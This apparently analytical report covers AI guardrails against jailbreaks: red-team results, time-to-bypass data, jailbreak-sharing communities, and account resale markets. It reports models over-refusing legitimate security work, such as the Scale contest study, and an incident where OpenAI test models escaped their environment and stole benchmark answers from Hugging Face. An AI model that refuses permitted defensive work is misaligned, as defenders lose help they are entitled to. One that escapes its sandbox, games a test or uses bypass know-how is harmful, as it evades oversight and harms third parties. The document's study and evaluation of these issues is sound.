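The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written bypass attempts. Without the filters, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent with them. The lighter version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to computing costs. This low refusal rate was measured on a different version from the one people spent thousands of hours trying to break.

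In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and the company judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week and gave participants an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an answer counted. Neither would happen in normal service, where the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the filters and retrain on what it found. The demonstration therefore left out the monitoring and repair that give the provider most of its advantage. Without them, the fixed filters held for less than a week against a few hundred motivated people.

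Cunningham and colleagues reported on the next version in January 2026. They tested four designs against outside attackers, using eight questions. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
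|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last design, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood about 1,700 hours of attack without a universal bypass. The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic estimates that the extra computing adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7 percent, which removes most of the financial reason to omit such a filter.

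The gain in security is less certain. If the new design were exactly as weak as the 2025 one, testers would find between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic's claim of an 87 percent drop in refusals also depends on the baseline, because it compares 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. Refusals fell by about a third compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design.

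The refusal rate across all traffic is low, at one in 2,000 requests, and some of those refusals were presumably justified, but this average mostly reflects people who never mention chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filter did, so chemists and biologists probably get refused much more often than the average user.

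A footnote in the paper is the best reason for caution about all these tests. Paid participants made 569,000 attempts on the third design without finding a universal bypass, but expert attackers working outside the reward scheme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Specialists may therefore still find a bypass when a few hundred bounty hunters have found none in a couple of months. Someone with a bypass worth more than the prize also has little reason to report it.

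### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, employs such specialists. Xander Davies, who leads this work there, reported how long his team took to find a universal bypass (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*).

Getting past the safeguards took about 10 minutes on one model, using a method that was already public, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold rise in expert effort. The report also notes that the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

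Both findings are true, and each side tends to quote one of them. Seven hours is a real obstacle to a bored teenager or a hurried fraudster, but it is one working day for a state-backed group. Davies calls hours of effort a rough measure, and the starting point makes the trend look somewhat better than it is, because the 10-minute model was broken with a publicly available bypass. He adds that his team's methods grow more sophisticated whenever the guardrails improve, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it".

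Newer figures, from tests of guardrails against computer crime, show no further rise. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news site The Decoder. The bypass worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its guardrails, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal bypasses in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those bypasses, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

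The provider noticed these bypasses before any attacker could use them and repaired them promptly, but the repairs did not generalise well. The bypasses also seem to have left the model's abilities intact, though other bypasses have reduced them. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two bypasses to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other.

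### What providers choose to protect

The institute's times also vary widely by subject and provider. On a single model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A user who posts a shocking answer on release day and a provider that reports strong protection may both be right, because they are talking about different subjects.

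More capable models don't close these gaps by themselves. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific reasoning explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies attributes the large gains to deliberate spending on separate filters and extra training. Anthropic's filters fit that pattern, since the company built them to block help with weapons of mass destruction, and they don't stop a model from writing a fraudulent letter.

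So seeing every request helps a provider only as far as it spends money on checking them, and it doesn't help with open-weight models run elsewhere or with less careful competitors. The provider pays for the filter while somebody else usually bears the loss, as with Anderson's British banks. Cheaper filters ease that problem, but a provider also has to decide what to forbid, which is much easier for some subjects than others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to scale up production of a nerve agent, but many have a good reason to ask for working attack code, often because they are paid to defend the system it would attack.

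## The view that guardrails hinder defenders more than attackers

Guardrails can mistake a security worker for an attacker, as Hugging Face's staff found when they investigated a break-in in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets let it run its own code on one of the company's servers. It then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The company's detection system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, flagged the compromise. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

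An AI agent had carried out the whole attack in small steps. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline from the company that covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute over four and a half days.

The log available in the first days held more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The staff first tried hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, according to the company, and no stolen passwords or keys went to an outside provider.

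Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. They affected the reconstruction of the attack, which had already been detected. The company advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

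Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine hostile code during an attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Both spoke before anyone had publicly identified the attacker, and Delangue assumed the attackers were people.

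On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. To see the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its public products. The models broke out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and stole them from its database. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

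Nobody had bypassed a guardrail, because the provider had switched its own off. Hugging Face's first statement had left open whether the attacker was using a bypassed hosted model or an open-weight one. The incident is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct a defender at a bad moment, but it doesn't show that criminals can get an equally capable hosted model to work for them.

The argument about defenders continued after the correction. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the episode helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. He recommended that policymakers test how useful American models are for defence,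 using tasks designed by working security staff.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and inviting other defenders to apply. Hugging Face has not named the models that refused, so it is unclear whether they included OpenAI's.

### Refusals in a student contest

A single incident can't show how often guardrails get in defenders' way. The most direct measurement comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect working computer systems from professional attackers. Because the requests were sent during the contest, the researchers treated all of them as legitimate.

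The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6 percent. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weak settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
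| Log analysis | 0% |

The log analysis in the contest evidently contained little that resembled an attack. But Hugging Face's log was full of the intruder's commands, so the zero in the table was no basis for predicting its experience.

Campbell and colleagues attribute the refusals mostly to the wording of the requests. Models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the others. The researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they compared different requests from different students, so the requests with attack words may also have been for riskier things.

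The percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained one of the listed words and that these produced about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another trigger. The researchers tested this by trying to predict refusals. Predictions based on the listed words and on statements that the user had permission scored 0.57 on the scale Brown and colleagues used for their detectors, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted more to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than to particular words.

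The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements and sent the requests again, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer a request it has just refused, and the paper doesn't report results for requests sent again unchanged. The refusal rate was 50 percent for requests with both an attack word and a statement of permission, but that figure seems to come from about ten requests.

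Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them falsely. Some distrust is reasonable, since a provider can't check what a user types and a model that believed every claim would be easy to fool. But it doesn't follow that a claim of permission should make a refusal more likely. In a companion article, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that permission should reach the model through the system around it instead of the user's text, which is roughly what trusted access schemes try to do. He also reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but this effect disappeared when the request also included attack words or claims of permission.

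### How far the contest results reach

All three models date from 2024, and providers have since changed their models and filters, so the results can't show whether the models of late 2026 refuse defenders more or less often than these did. The users were students, and an experienced analyst might word requests differently or know which tool to try next. The study also looked at single requests, so it doesn't show how many students got an answer on the second try.

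The word "legitimate" applies more to the contest than to the content of each request. One student, practising for a contest try-out, asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. An attacker might make the same request, so a provider that sees only the text could reasonably refuse it, even though the student had good reason to ask.

The number of refusals is uncertain. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and then checked 200 answers by hand. The search classed 50 percent of those 200 as refusals, while human reviewers classed 35 percent as refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their figures are upper bounds, but the search also missed some refusals. Their agreement figures imply that about 65 of the 100 answers the search flagged were real refusals, as were about five of the 100 it did not flag. If those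 proportions held for all 2,390 requests, the true total would be about 294, almost the same as the published 291. The overall rate may therefore be about right, even if the search misjudged many individual answers.

The sources differ on what the 12.2 percent includes. The paper says it covers outright refusals, deflections and vague answers. Campbell's article describes it as outright refusals and says that adding vague answers would raise it.

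The most serious gap in the evidence for the claim about attackers is that nobody tested the models with attackers' requests. Campbell and colleagues write that attackers face no such obstacle because they can use bypasses or models without safeguards, but the study didn't test this. The researchers also say they compared each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but they don't include the result in their findings, so it's unclear whether refusals hurt the students. The study shows that guardrails hindered legitimate users, but not that they hindered attackers less.

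### Why defenders outnumber attackers among the refused

Suppose a hosted model receives 10,000 security requests, each from a different person, and 1 percent are malicious. Its guardrails catch 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly refuse 12.2 percent of the others. The 12.2 percent figure comes from Scale's study, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. In this example, the guardrails block 90 attackers, let 10 through and refuse about 1,208 defenders.

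That is more than 13 defenders for every attacker, even though the guardrails are over seven times as likely to refuse an attacker. Defenders make up most of the refused because they make up most of the users. The ratio changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Malicious share | Legitimate requests refused | Attackers blocked | Defenders refused | Defenders per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
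| 1% | 12.2% | 90 | 1,208 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 12.2% | 9 | 1,219 | 135 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 900 | 1,098 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |

Better filters could lower the wrongful refusal rate towards the one in the last row, but just loosening a filter would also let more attackers through. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared a range of defences on general requests. The most conservative ones often refused safe requests, while the one that refused the fewest safe requests was also less effective against unsafe ones. The results varied with both the model and the defence, so a provider can't assume that a refusal rate measured on another provider's model applies to its own.

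People who say that guardrails hinder defenders more may mean that guardrails refuse more defenders than attackers, that a given defender is more likely to be refused than a given attacker, or that refusals set defenders back more in total. In the example, the first claim is true and the second is false. The third depends on how much a refusal sets back each side, which the example doesn't specify.

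### The safety penalty

Talos, the threat research group at the network equipment company Cisco, calls the burden guardrails place on defenders a "safety penalty". Most companies can't afford to build or run a leading AI model, so their security teams rely on models hosted by other companies. When such a model refuses to explain malicious code, the analyst has to do the work by hand, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

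Talos argues that guardrails don't hinder attackers, who don't need a bypass because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that does refuse. Talos adds that hosted models used to be so much better that defenders could put up with the refusals, but open-weight models have closed most of the gap. Defenders therefore accept more restrictions for a smaller advantage.

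Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response to the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face itself did not say how long any delay lasted, and stressed how quickly the analysis went. Talos also says that state-backed groups moved to models they run themselves after providers banned them, but it names no group. It gives no figures on refusals and advises security teams to measure the refusals they encounter.

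The argument also depends on how good open-weight models have become. If they are nearly as capable as hosted ones, neither attackers nor defenders with the right equipment lose much when a hosted model refuses them. If hosted models are still well ahead, refusals hurt defenders more, but they also keep attackers from using the more capable models. Refusals mainly hurt defenders if open-weight models are good enough for attackers but defenders can't easily run them. Talos says most companies are in this position, since graphics processors are expensive, can take months to obtain and need specialist staff. Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model quickly because hosting models is its business.

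Attackers also need hardware and skill to run a large model. A well-funded group can manage that, but a petty criminal may find it as hard as a small hospital does. Talos's comparison is therefore most convincing when a capable attacker faces a small security team.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Many of the complaints in spring and summer 2026 concerned Anthropic. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking the company's coding assistant in April to look for interesting patterns in new settings of Git, a tool for managing code. The assistant blocked the request as a usage policy violation and referred him to a form for verified security workers.

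Anthropic released a much more capable model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strict guardrails, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved security organisations, had fewer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the public version would sometimes block harmless requests. The public version's filters acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, though that average covers all users. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported that security researchers soon complained about the guardrails.

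When a filter flags a request, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and tells the user. A defender whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets an answer from a less capable model, unless that older model also refuses.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Security teams routinely write such code to understand a flaw and check that a repair works. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said the requests were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Because Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign nationals, it withdrew both models from everyone.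 Some US organisations regained access to Mythos in late June, but Fable didn't return until 1 July.

Anthropic's own tests support the critics on one point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and admitted that the filter would flag more harmless coding work. The company had an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its tests are right, the filter denied attackers little, because they could get the same code elsewhere. Defenders also lost little, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that passed the test. They probably lost more during the 19 days without Fable, which resulted from a government order, not a guardrail.

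Anthropic defends the wrongful refusals as a "safety margin". It sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. On this reasoning, some of the refusals that annoy defenders also help keep attackers out. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable than for earlier models.

Outsiders can't easily judge how wide the margin needs to be. Anthropic reported that Fable complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner added one of 30 published bypass techniques. That test measures protection against attackers, but the company gave no matching figure for how often Fable blocked security workers. Such figures would show how much each gain in protection hinders defenders.

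Anthropic has also shown that a filter can become more precise. It consulted experts, rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the filter now blocks far fewer harmless requests while still generally catching harmful ones. This may be harder to do for attack code, which defenders also need.

### What a refusal costs each side

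Supporters of strict guardrails can answer that a refusal delays a defender but may stop an attacker. Hugging Face's staff found another model and finished their work, while a fraudster with no other way to write hostile code may have to give up. If so, a guardrail that refuses 13 defenders for every attacker could still be worthwhile.

If each wrongful refusal in the illustrative figures wastes ten minutes, the 1,208 refusals waste about 200 hours of defenders' time, or 2.2 hours for each of the 90 blocked attackers. The guardrail does more good than harm if blocking an attacker prevents, on average, more than 2.2 hours' worth of damage, and most people would accept that trade.

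The case for guardrails is weaker if blocked attackers can find the same help elsewhere. If *s* is the share who can't, stopping one attacker must prevent more damage than 13.4/*s* wrongful refusals cause. If none can, *s* is 1 and the threshold is the 2.2 hours above. If nine in ten switch to another model, *s* is 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 22 hours, or about 270 hours if the refusals come during emergencies and defenders lose two hours to each. A serious break-in at a hospital could easily do more damage than that, but many malicious requests would never have led to one.

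Ten minutes is probably too low for a team under attack. The intruder at Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour, so if a similar intruder were still active, an hour spent finding another model could allow significant further damage. Attackers can usually choose when to work, so they can find out before an attack which models will refuse them and arrange an alternative, whereas an unprepared defender may learn of the problem only after the break-in. Defenders can remove much of this difference by preparing, as Hugging Face's advice implies, but small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

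Refusals may also do more harm when defenders hand work to AI agents. Campbell and colleagues, who didn't test any agents, warn that a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent may fail unnoticed and leave the system exposed. Hugging Face was using agents for the analysis that was blocked, and its staff noticed and replaced the model. There might have been no one to do that if the agents had been running unattended at night.

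Trusted access reduces wrongful refusals but doesn't end them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that filters may still block some permitted work after approval. The program aims to review even the most basic applications within two days, which is little help to a company that applies after an attack has begun.

The Hugging Face incident also shows what can happen without guardrails. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the models' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's judgement of its own product, and guardrails that detect an attack may not stop it in time. If OpenAI is right, though, the guardrails it left off could have saved Hugging Face much more work than other providers' guardrails caused it. This reasoning applies only to attacks that run on hosted models.

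## Who finds bypasses first: evidence from online communities

An attacker in the right chat group can copy a bypass that another member has posted instead of finding one himself. The size of his head start depends on whether the posted bypasses work and whether the provider reads the same posts. Researchers have studied some public groups, and lawsuits and company reports describe a few closed ones.

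### Reddit and Discord in 2023

Shen and colleagues built one of the earliest large collections of bypasses, from when ChatGPT was new. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. About 9 percent were bypasses. The researchers identified these mostly by the tags users had put on their own posts, so the collection probably includes bypasses that never worked.

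Bypasses usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. For example, the original "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. From September 2023, though, the websites supplied at least three quarters of the bypasses, and some kinds appeared only there.

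The 23 days measure the time between a prompt appearing in one public place and appearing in another, not attackers' lead over defenders. An OpenAI employee who read Reddit could have seen a prompt there as soon as anyone else.

Shen and colleagues also describe 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of prompts with similar wording, not groups of people. About 91 percent of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, perhaps because people copy and adapt the prompts that work.

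One of the larger clusters, which the researchers named "Anarchy", stayed on Discord for much longer than usual, taking 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing these prompts on Discord had asked others not to post them in public, to avoid detection, so the delay may have been deliberate. The last prompt in the cluster dates from 159 days after the first, so a provider that monitored only Reddit could have seen the cluster for only about its last 17 days.

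The researchers could still read these requests for secrecy. They had found the Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and looking through the 20 servers with the most members. Anyone with an invitation could join. The sample left out smaller and unlisted servers, which people who really wanted to keep a bypass secret would probably have used.

Of the 803 accounts that posted bypasses, 632 shared only one. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, which would be about 18 percent of the collection. The most active account posted 36 bypasses on three Discord servers over 250 days and soon moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. For an attacker with little skill, the main benefit of belonging to such a group may be access to the work of a few persistent people.

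### Prompts in circulation in 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) looked for newer bypasses between January and May 2025. Their software checked Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub every hour. A keyword search and then a language model picked out posts that seemed to contain a bypass. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 198 prompts, all from public English-language sources. They then made 71 altered versions of each prompt and tested them on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

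| Source | Prompts collected | Share of prompts | Tests that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Gasmi and colleagues report that 42.9 percent of "first-seen" jailbreaks came from Discord. But they took a single snapshot and did not track prompts between sites, so they couldn't tell where a prompt appeared first. The figure is Discord's share of what their software collected, and it would have been different if the software had joined other servers.

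The models gave harmful answers in only 2.0 percent of all tests, refused in 52.9 percent, and gave something in between in 44.9 percent. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.6 percent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. If each try were independent and had a 2 percent chance of success, an attacker would need 35 tries for an even chance of at least one harmful answer.

A group member probably does better than the 2 percent average because he doesn't have to pick prompts at random. Shen and colleagues noticed that the comments under a bypass often discussed whether it worked. If a few prompts succeed often and most never do, those comments can lead a newcomer to the ones that work.

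The average may also include duplicate prompts. Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 tests, more than they planned, and attribute the excess to retries after technical failures. But the total is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and 312 is the number of prompts they had before removing duplicates. If they tested the duplicates too, prompts that many people reposted weigh more heavily in the results.

The researchers gave each prompt a risk score out of 100. None scored above 47, and they infer that people keep the most dangerous bypasses in private or criminal circles. The low scores are consistent with attackers holding their best bypasses in reserve, but also with very dangerous bypasses being rare. The scores are also hard to interpret because a third of the initial score depended on how much attention a prompt had attracted, so a powerful bypass known to five people would have scored low on that part.

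### More trade, less of it in the open

In December 2025 Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). Shen and colleagues had used that forum as a source. X published new terms, in force from January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking. Such bans may make bypasses harder for casual users to find, but they also take away a place where providers and researchers could read them.

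In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Emma Stevens, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, places AI abuse between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, GitHub and Telegram channels, and in direct messages and conversations that resemble a marketplace. She says the early prompts were mostly unverified and often useless, and that users have since moved on to more elaborate approaches. According to the security company ZeroFox, around the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, a user of a criminal forum asked whether anyone had tried a bypass on them and claimed that Telegram channels were selling bypass prompts cheaply. The question shows interest in the new models but doesn't show that anyone had a working bypass. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, so they have a reason to make the trade sound important.

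The largest recent count, *TeleHunt* (2026), covers crime on Telegram in general. It draws on 172 million messages from 6,022 communities and classes 3,471 of the communities as criminal. Of these, 1,636 dealt mainly in fraud tools and 1,366 in cyberattacks. It has no separate category for AI bypasses, so it doesn't show how many of the communities trade in them.

Most of the communities these searches found were public or had only light entry checks, so an outsider could easily get in. But searches that started from different places seldom led to the same communities, which suggests that many more remain to be found. Suppose two independent searches each find 1,000 communities. If 500 appear in both, there are probably about 2,000 overall, but if only 50 do, there may be about 20,000.

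### First, compared with whom

Neither Shen's nor Gasmi's group compared attackers with defenders. Both relied on the dates of posts, which show when someone shared a bypass, not when anyone found it. Gasmi and colleagues write that online communities share and refine bypasses "often weeks or months" before formal security assessments include them. That may be right, but assessments take months to prepare, and a provider can act on a post the day it appears.

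Testers find working bypasses too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 bypasses. Most came from experienced testers, who had either submitted them to Anthropic's reward scheme or worked for the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The others came from academic papers. This is evidence that testers are good at finding bypasses. None of the 28 came from forums, but the researchers hadn't set out to sample forums, so that isn't evidence that criminals are bad at finding them.

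Before a model's release, testers nearly always find bypasses first, because the public can't try the model yet. OpenAI received the UK AI Security Institute's bypasses of GPT-5.6 at that stage. After release, many more people are looking. As in Anderson's argument about Paddy and Brian, the value of testing then depends on whether testers find the same bypasses that attackers later use.

A provider could measure who finds bypasses first by counting how many of the bypasses in its live traffic its testers had already reported. A share of 90 percent would mean that attackers had only a small head start, however many prompts circulated on Discord, while 10 percent would mean that the testers were searching in the wrong places. Published studies of forums can't provide this number because only the provider has both the traffic and the testers' reports.

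People who post bypasses online are a poor stand-in for attackers. Someone who publishes a bypass to show off gives it to fraudsters and the provider on the same day, and a tester may publish one after the provider has fixed it. Who benefits more from a post depends on how long the bypass keeps working, and a provider that fixes it quickly can benefit more than a fraudster who is slow to use it.

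If the private group's members keep a bypass to themselves for 142 days, they have a lead over a provider that relies on reading public posts. Their lead is smaller over a provider that monitors its own traffic, because they still have to use the bypass on the provider's servers.

### Accounts for sale

To use a bypass for weeks, an attacker also needs an account that stays open. Attackers can buy access in a market that developed mostly to serve other people. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and many researchers there use unofficial resellers.

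Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers by searching the code that accompanies academic papers. The services appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by journals or conferences. The researchers don't treat buying from a reseller as misconduct in itself. Fifteen of the 17 sellers were individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

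Buyers often didn't get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by comparing their answers with those of known models. Of the 24 offers, 11 (45.8 percent) failed this identity check. When the researchers ran the check on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly failed about 3 percent of the correctly labeled ones, so error alone would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures.

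Not all the failures look like fraud. In four cases, the answers resembled those of a small open-weight model from another company, including one where the reseller had advertised GPT-5. In three more, they resembled those of an older or simpler model from the same developer. In the remaining four, the buyer seems to have received a newer or larger model than the one advertised. A dishonest reseller would be unlikely to do that on purpose, so these cases look more like carelessness by the reseller or an error in the test.

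The substitutions matter to attackers as much as to scientists. One Google model answered 83.8 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Resold models weren't reliably easier to misuse, either. With a published bypass technique, the same model scored 0.90 for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Another model scored slightly higher through one reseller than through its official service. Zhang and colleagues tested only three resellers, which they found through academic work, so resellers that cater to criminals may be better or worse.

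*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services and give it away. Of these projects, 93 percent started in 2026.

### A group that sold both

Microsoft's case against the group it calls Storm-2139 shows how criminals can sell bypasses. Members used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Some members made the tools, others supplied them to customers at various prices, and the customers used them mainly to make sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented. Customers bought the bypass and the account together, so they didn't have to know how either worked.

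Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court on 19 December 2024. By 10 January 2025 a judge had authorized the company to seize a website central to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had also identified two people in the United States. These dates show how fast the court case moved, but not how long the group's customers had been using the service before Microsoft noticed.

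Microsoft was reading the group's channels when members, after the seizure, speculated there about who the unnamed defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members also emailed the lawyers, blaming one another. According to one message, a single service had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published this figure without confirming it.

Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* that the seizure cut off the group's income. Microsoft is judging its own work, however, and an earlier case in the same list suggests a more modest result. Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. After Microsoft seized the Vietnamese group's websites and servers, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent, which still left a large market.

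### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The largest published numbers come from Anthropic and mostly concern companies that collected Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

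By September the scale had grown. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to people affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it is accusing competitors and supports US export controls that it thinks such copying undermines. But the figures suggest that a ban delays a well-funded customer of these networks very little.

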